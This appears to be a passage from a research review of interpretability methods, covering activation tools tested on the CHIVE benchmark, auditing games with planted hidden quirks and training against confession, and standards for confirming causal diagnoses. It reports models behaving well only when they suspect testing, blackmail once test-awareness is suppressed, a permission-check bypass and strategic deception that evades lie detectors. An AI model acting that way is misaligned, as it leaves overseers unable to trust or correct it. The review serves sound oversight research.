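An explanation that humans do not eat meat, for example, is more general than one that Muslims do not eat pork, because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models now long out of date, had a precision of about 80 percent on questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise.

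High precision may not be due to the explanation, since the reader might have predicted the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The study tested 18 models on tasks such as deciding from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. The models' explanations of their own answers delivered 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent delivers a quarter of the possible improvement. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

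### Activation tools added nothing to the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues asked the same question about interpretability tools. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and one of the claims about Gemma, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In three other conditions, Opus could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

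The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
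| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B or when the researchers changed the number of queries. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably does not explain the results.

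The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims about Gemma, an AI judge found only three (0.6 percent) for which the NLA's output explicitly stated that the edited factor caused the behaviour. The figure rose to 1.2 percent when the judge read the NLA's descriptions of every token instead of only those Opus had selected. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they mostly repeated what was already clear from the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

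The tools did affect individual predictions. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

In one case where the NLA misled Opus, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that the default did not matter.

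The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The edit added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and Opus correctly concluded that the edit would make no difference.

### What the null result covers

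The researchers gave the predictors read-only access to the model because steering or activation patching would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against using activation edits to test a diagnosis. It also doesn't cover methods that use the model's weights, such as attribution graphs, which might show the missing connection between cause and behaviour.

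The highest achievable score is unknown, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. But the transcript-only score was well below 1, and other tests suggest that a higher score was possible. The tools still did not help when the researchers repeated the comparison on a reasoning model and kept only claims about which the baseline was unsure.

The choice of behaviours is a more serious limitation. CHIVE studies behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can isolate, and most of them are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Developers use interpretability tools for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. More sophisticated behaviours might have clearer internal representations.

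The selection also favours the transcript because Opus thought of the possible causes by reading prompts and responses and by running experiments on them. Causes that nobody would suspect from the text are therefore unlikely to be among the claims, but activation tools might be most useful for finding them.

Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result discouraging for harder cases, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Their example is a system card reporting that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, and reading its activations does not show that.

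### Why the tools do better on planted quirks

The three tools had helped in earlier tests called auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to find it. But the results of these games are also mixed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. In one of the four models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

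On average, the benefit was much smaller and depended on how the model had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received basic training not to confess it. For these models, tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. These tools made almost no difference when the model had instead learned from example conversations, and they reduced success by 3 to 4 points when it had received stronger training against confessing. SAEs helped little overall. The best tool had the model continue a wide variety of texts outside the chat format, without using its internals, and raised the overall success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent.

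Planted quirks can be easy to detect because training on a narrow subject affects the model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how training had changed a model's activations on the first five tokens of random web pages. When they added the average change to the activations during a chat, the model wrote text resembling its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, began writing about cake when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI auditor with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

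An auditor of such a model can look for a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as cake. This doesn't work on CHIVE's claims, because the cause is usually something in the prompt that looks normal there, such as the parameter name "max".

The same quirk can be much easier or harder to detect depending on how the model acquired it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often. An auditor using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in these models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another trained model's responses.

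It is less clear whether adding unrelated training data hides a quirk. Minder and colleagues found that the added data mostly removed the traces. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, the added data substantially reduced the activation oracles' accuracy in two, increased it in two and made little difference in the other four.

CHIVE differs from auditing games in both the origin of the behaviour and the task. In the games, the auditor must discover an unknown behaviour, whereas CHIVE's predictors are told the behaviour and judge whether a particular edit will change it. Running CHIVE on models with planted quirks would help show which difference accounts for the result.

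### Guessing the causes without the tools

The tools might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four behaviours from the NLA study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies and the answer thrashing. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. Both models' training data predates the NLA study, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

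The cause reported in the NLA study was the first guess in 57 of the 80 lists and among the first three in 74. The lowest result was for the Russian replies, where Opus 4.5 had the reported cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 lists. These causes were not hard to guess, at least for a language model with a good description of the behaviour.

The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included hints. Four published cases are a small sample, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. An NLA could still help investigators choose between the guesses, but CHIVE's main test showed no such benefit.

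### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed two models their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

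The training also helped on a task that was not in the training data. In one version, the user described a moral dispute and added their own opinion, and the model was then asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9 percent of those where it had not. The larger model improved much less, going from never answering yes to answering yes in 11 percent of the cases where that was correct.

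This improvement need not involve introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. When the claims were about Llama, Qwen likewise learned to predict Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had apparently learned general patterns in how the other model behaves.

Training the models to write full explanations of their behaviour was less successful. These explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

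A follow-up, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), used CHIVE to help train an "observer". This is an additional role within Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. The first stage of training used examples of questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. The second used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions and 4,520 CHIVE questions. For each CHIVE question, the observer reasoned about an edit and predicted the new behaviour rate p, and received a reward of

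1 − (p − y)²

where y is the measured rate, adjusted slightly for the small number of samples. This formula rewards the observer for giving accurate probabilities.

The observer then took five tests on new tasks, such as detecting lies and attempts to cheat on coding problems. When it reasoned before answering, the second stage raised its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3, a much larger model that only read the transcripts. This gain can't be attributed to CHIVE alone, because the second stage also included the multiple-choice questions. The observer did better without reasoning, scoring 0.907, compared with 0.796 for activation oracles. But its score was already about that high after the first stage, so CHIVE's data can't explain this result.

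The follow-up also reports that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. Two larger models with the same training as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without this training, so the two models may have scored poorly because the training did not work well on them, rather than because they did not share the assistant's weights.

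Another task in the follow-up was to predict features of the assistant's response, such as its opening words, from the prompt alone. Activation oracles did best, and were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the observer and 48 percent for GLM-5.3. Their training on predicting behaviour gave them an advantage, but the result suggests that activations can help to predict what a model will do next. CHIVE's predictors, by contrast, had to judge how a different prompt would change the response, and they had activations only from the original prompt.

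## Proposed standards for calling a diagnosis confirmed

Researchers have not agreed on when to call a diagnosis confirmed. Karvonen and colleagues kept an explanation if experiments on the prompt supported it, while studies of features usually test whether editing activations has an effect. Recent proposals try to set a common standard. One would require claims that new inputs could refute, another would require statistical comparisons with networks that have learned nothing, and a third would require controls specific to the variable named in the diagnosis.

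### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Lin and Liu (*Position*, 2026) searched ten prominent interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had one, although six discussed some assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a measure such as the size of a patching effect, without separately explaining why the measure would support the claim. The misleading directions in GPT-2 showed that a patch can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use the patched direction.

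Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand. In a larger audit of 30 papers, they counted between 19 and 26 with the same problem, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two raters. The raters found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but this is weak evidence because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text.

A separate paper, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence showed. For example, a paper might write that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that changing the component changes the output. The researchers had to guess how readers would understand such verbs, so they describe the mismatches as potential gaps.

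Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it and number its assumptions. Authors should also say what finding would count against each assumption and how the conclusions would change if it failed.

### Two readings of one neuron

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* sets three conditions for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the inputs. It should also be predictive, meaning it implies what will happen in untested conditions.

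The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model used the masculine. It may associate doctors with men, or it may use the masculine by default, as is common in Spanish.

Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model write "el", and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The model might be using profession as a proxy for gender, or it might be using gender directly. Both explanations predict the same activity on sentences like those in the training data, so repeating the analysis on such sentences can't show which is right. Turning the neuron down can't either, because both predict that "el" would become less likely. The researchers would need to test sentences that break the pattern, such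 as ones about a female doctor.

| New sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If the neuron responds to men |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor lost her stethoscope" | Active | Inactive |
| "The nurse lost his stethoscope" | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron were active on both sentences, it would probably respond to either property. If it were active on neither, it might need both.

The paper is right that a neuron that responds to men would not itself imply bias, but the model could still be biased, because an earlier layer might infer from the word "doctor" that the person is a man and then activate the neuron. Researchers could test for bias more directly by editing the input, replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the original sentence, which mentions no gender. A model that uses the masculine by default should write "el enfermero", while one that relies on stereotypes would probably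 write "la enfermera".

The paper also rates four families of methods against its three conditions, and none meets all of them. For instance, SAEs fail the reproducibility condition, while probes pass it. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Reproducibility is also weak evidence in favour of a probe if the probe finds the same concept in a network with random weights.

### Comparisons with random networks

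The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for false positives that arise by chance.

Interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations that don't describe anything a network has learned. Probes, SAEs, circuit searches and saliency maps have all produced such explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

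The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive, and did much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT also beat chance, and probes on the trained network were not significantly better at any layer. A randomised network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "terrible" usually come from a bad review.

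When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised versions. A third experiment probed the small language model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places. The numbers that represent each token before the first layer already accounted for about 45 percent of the variance, and about 38 percent remained after they had passed through randomised layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than this. Comparing the results only with chance would have made all of this information seem to come from the model's computation, although much of it was already present in the tokens.

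*Dead Salmons* calls this test a low bar. Passing it shows that training added something, but not that the model uses it. The test is also hard to apply to model failures, because a network with random weights doesn't refuse questions or cite papers. The paper lists other comparisons, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random or using a partly trained network. Each rules out a different alternative explanation, so researchers need to report which one they chose.

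Even a result that passes all these comparisons may fit several explanations. The paper illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal values, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting B to 0 never changes the output, which suggests that A is the whole mechanism, but setting A to 0 never changes it either, which equally suggests B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple.

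A different edit shows that neither A nor B is the whole mechanism. If researchers set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if B were the whole mechanism. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A in the same way. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which edits will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that still fits the results, rather than just the one the method found.

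### Controls for the variable that the diagnosis names

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a stricter comparison and tests it on a cause planted in the prompt. Before each multiple-choice question, the study added a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular option was right. The expert's option was always wrong. This cue raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

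When Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen the answer, they attributed it to the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of their explanations. The study tested whether the cue still influenced the computation that produced the explanation, even if the text didn't mention it. Three kinds of evidence seemed to show that it did, and each needed its own control.

The first was that a few components appeared to carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, they had 2.42 times the effect of random components of the same kind in the same layers. On another set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.

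Second, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation changed the model's output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named there.

The third was a set of directions that indicated which option the expert had named. They accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variance in how the activations changed when the cue changed. Eftekharizadeh removed these directions at one position and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, as a percentage of how far they moved when the cue itself changed. The largest effect was 0.28 percent, in Llama 3.2 3B.

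Random directions chosen to resemble the model's activations had a clearly smaller effect, so a researcher using only this control would have accepted the result. The stricter control was to shuffle the labels that said which option the expert had named, then fit new directions in the same way. For these, the study calculated

R = |effect of the shuffled direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

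The standard requires the upper end of the 95 percent interval for R to be below 0.5. In Llama 3.2 3B, R was between 0.61 and 0.76, so most of the effect didn't depend on the directions having the right labels. Of the other two models, one showed no effect and one showed an effect of about 0.01 percent, which also failed the standard.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the value along the cue direction with its value under a different cue. This had about 0.05 percent of the effect of changing the cue itself. The edits were about three times as large as those along the shuffled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, because the activations differed more along the cue direction, even though all the directions had the same length. The size of the edits could therefore explain why the cue direction had a larger effect.

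Eftekharizadeh set the tests and thresholds before looking at the final data. This mattered for the fourth model, where removing the cue direction had a statistically significant effect on the questions used for design choices but not on the final ones.

The study leaves open whether the cue influenced the explanations, and Eftekharizadeh describes the failed tests only as "not established". The edits changed one direction at one position, but the expert's sentence stayed in the prompt, so the model could still get the cue from there. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a passed test wouldn't have shown which change mattered.

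The shuffled control is still useful because researchers can apply it to any direction they fit from labelled examples. For a direction that separates violent prompts from harmless ones, they would shuffle the "violent" and "harmless" labels, fit a new direction, and check whether it changes refusals nearly as much as the original.

### Three views of how much evidence is enough

On one view, a diagnosis is confirmed if it correctly predicts the effects of new input edits. Input edits use prompts that a model could receive in practice, so they avoid the unnatural activations that can make activation edits misleading. They also don't disable any components, so backup components have no damage to compensate for, and anyone who can query the model can repeat them. In the translation example, new sentences distinguished between two readings that an activation edit could not. If researchers choose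 inputs for which rival diagnoses make different predictions, a false diagnosis should eventually make a wrong one.

Inputs that isolate one explanation are hard to find. When Gemma misread a function because of its parameter names, renaming the parameters would have helped under either of two proposed mechanisms, so an improvement could not show which one was right. Researchers also can't easily write a prompt that removes a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested and changes nothing else.

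On a second view, researchers must also show mediation, because a diagnosis makes a claim about an internal state Z, which input edits alone don't test. Joshi and colleagues add that knowing which mechanism is at work would help researchers predict when a result will stop holding. For example, edits to a model's factual knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. Two mechanisms may produce the same output on every prompt researchers have tried but different outputs on a new one.

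This is a good reason to test Z, but fresh inputs are still needed because activation edits, too, show an effect only on the prompts tested, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

The third view is that a diagnosis should be judged by whether it helps solve a practical problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to hold this view. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations from a few features. It later concluded that it had learned far more by trying SAEs on tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a long-term goal and trying the simplest methods first.

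Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The auditors had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

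This success partly depends on mediation. The 8 percent figure is informative about real use only if the edit removed the model's suspicion, rather than causing misbehaviour as a side effect. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty, and notes that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. The DeepMind team also recognises this danger. For instance, a lie detector that catches only open admissions could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception.

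The first and third views overlap more than they seem to. For projects that aim at understanding, the DeepMind team accepts making a correct, non-obvious prediction as the task, such as finding the smallest prompt change that stops a model from acting deceptively. The team also no longer considers methods that look inside a model inherently more rigorous than those that don't.

The views differ on whether a diagnosis is confirmed if it has correctly predicted the effects of new input edits but nobody has tested the internal state it proposes. On the first view, it is confirmed. On the second, only the effect of X on Y is confirmed. On the third, it depends on what the researchers want to use the diagnosis for.

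| Use of the diagnosis | Evidence needed | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reword prompts to avoid the failure | Input edits that work on fresh prompts | The internal state |
| Watch activations for signs of the failure | Accurate warnings on fresh data, with few false alarms | Whether the state causes the failure |
| Steer the model away from the failure | Activation edits that reduce it without damaging other answers | What normally produces the state |
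| Argue that good behaviour in tests will continue in real use | Evidence for both links and for how much of the effect passes through the state | Very little |

*Dead Salmons* offers a way to reconcile the views. No single explanation of a network is right for every purpose, but once researchers have stated the purpose, there is a factual answer to which explanation serves it best. The first view's standard is enough for debugging a prompt. Safety arguments that rest on a model's beliefs or motives need the second view's standard, because a different internal cause could lead to different behaviour in real use. Either way, researchers can avoid much of the dispute by saying which link they have confirmed instead of calling the whole diagnosis confirmed.

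### A combined checklist

The following checklist combines the common elements of the proposals with the tests of input edits and activation edits. None of these works contains the whole checklist.

1. Write down the prediction before running the test. Include the edit, the expected change in the behaviour rate and the result that would count against the diagnosis.
2. Name a plausible rival diagnosis and find an input for which the two predict different results.
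3. Change one factor in the input, using several wordings, and measure the behaviour rate over many responses.
4. Make a control edit of similar size that should have no effect if the diagnosis is right.
5. If the diagnosis names an internal state, edit that state using values it takes on real inputs. Compare the effect with that of a random or shuffled feature, and check that the edits are equally large.
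6. Repeat the tests on inputs that played no part in forming the diagnosis.
7. Report the predictions that failed and the explanations that still fit.

Writing the prediction first prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the result. The activation edit comes after the input edits because it is harder to interpret, and because there is no effect to explain if changing the input doesn't affect the failure.

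The checklist is for testing diagnoses, not finding them. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its standards, and the DeepMind team allows a limited period of free exploration before asking for a test. Researchers could follow the checklist without learning much, for example by choosing a rival explanation that nobody believes. Lin and Liu acknowledge a similar risk with the sections they propose, which authors could fill with standard phrases.

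The investigation of the function Gemma misread satisfies several of the steps. The agent tried several new names for the parameters without changing anything else, and it also tried a larger edit, which had little effect on the error. But under the last step, it should have reported the rival explanation, that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug, as unresolved rather than refuted.

All the edits described earlier concern one script, so a claim about misleading names in general would need tests on other functions. To claim that Gemma represented "max" as an upper limit, researchers would have to find that representation and edit it.
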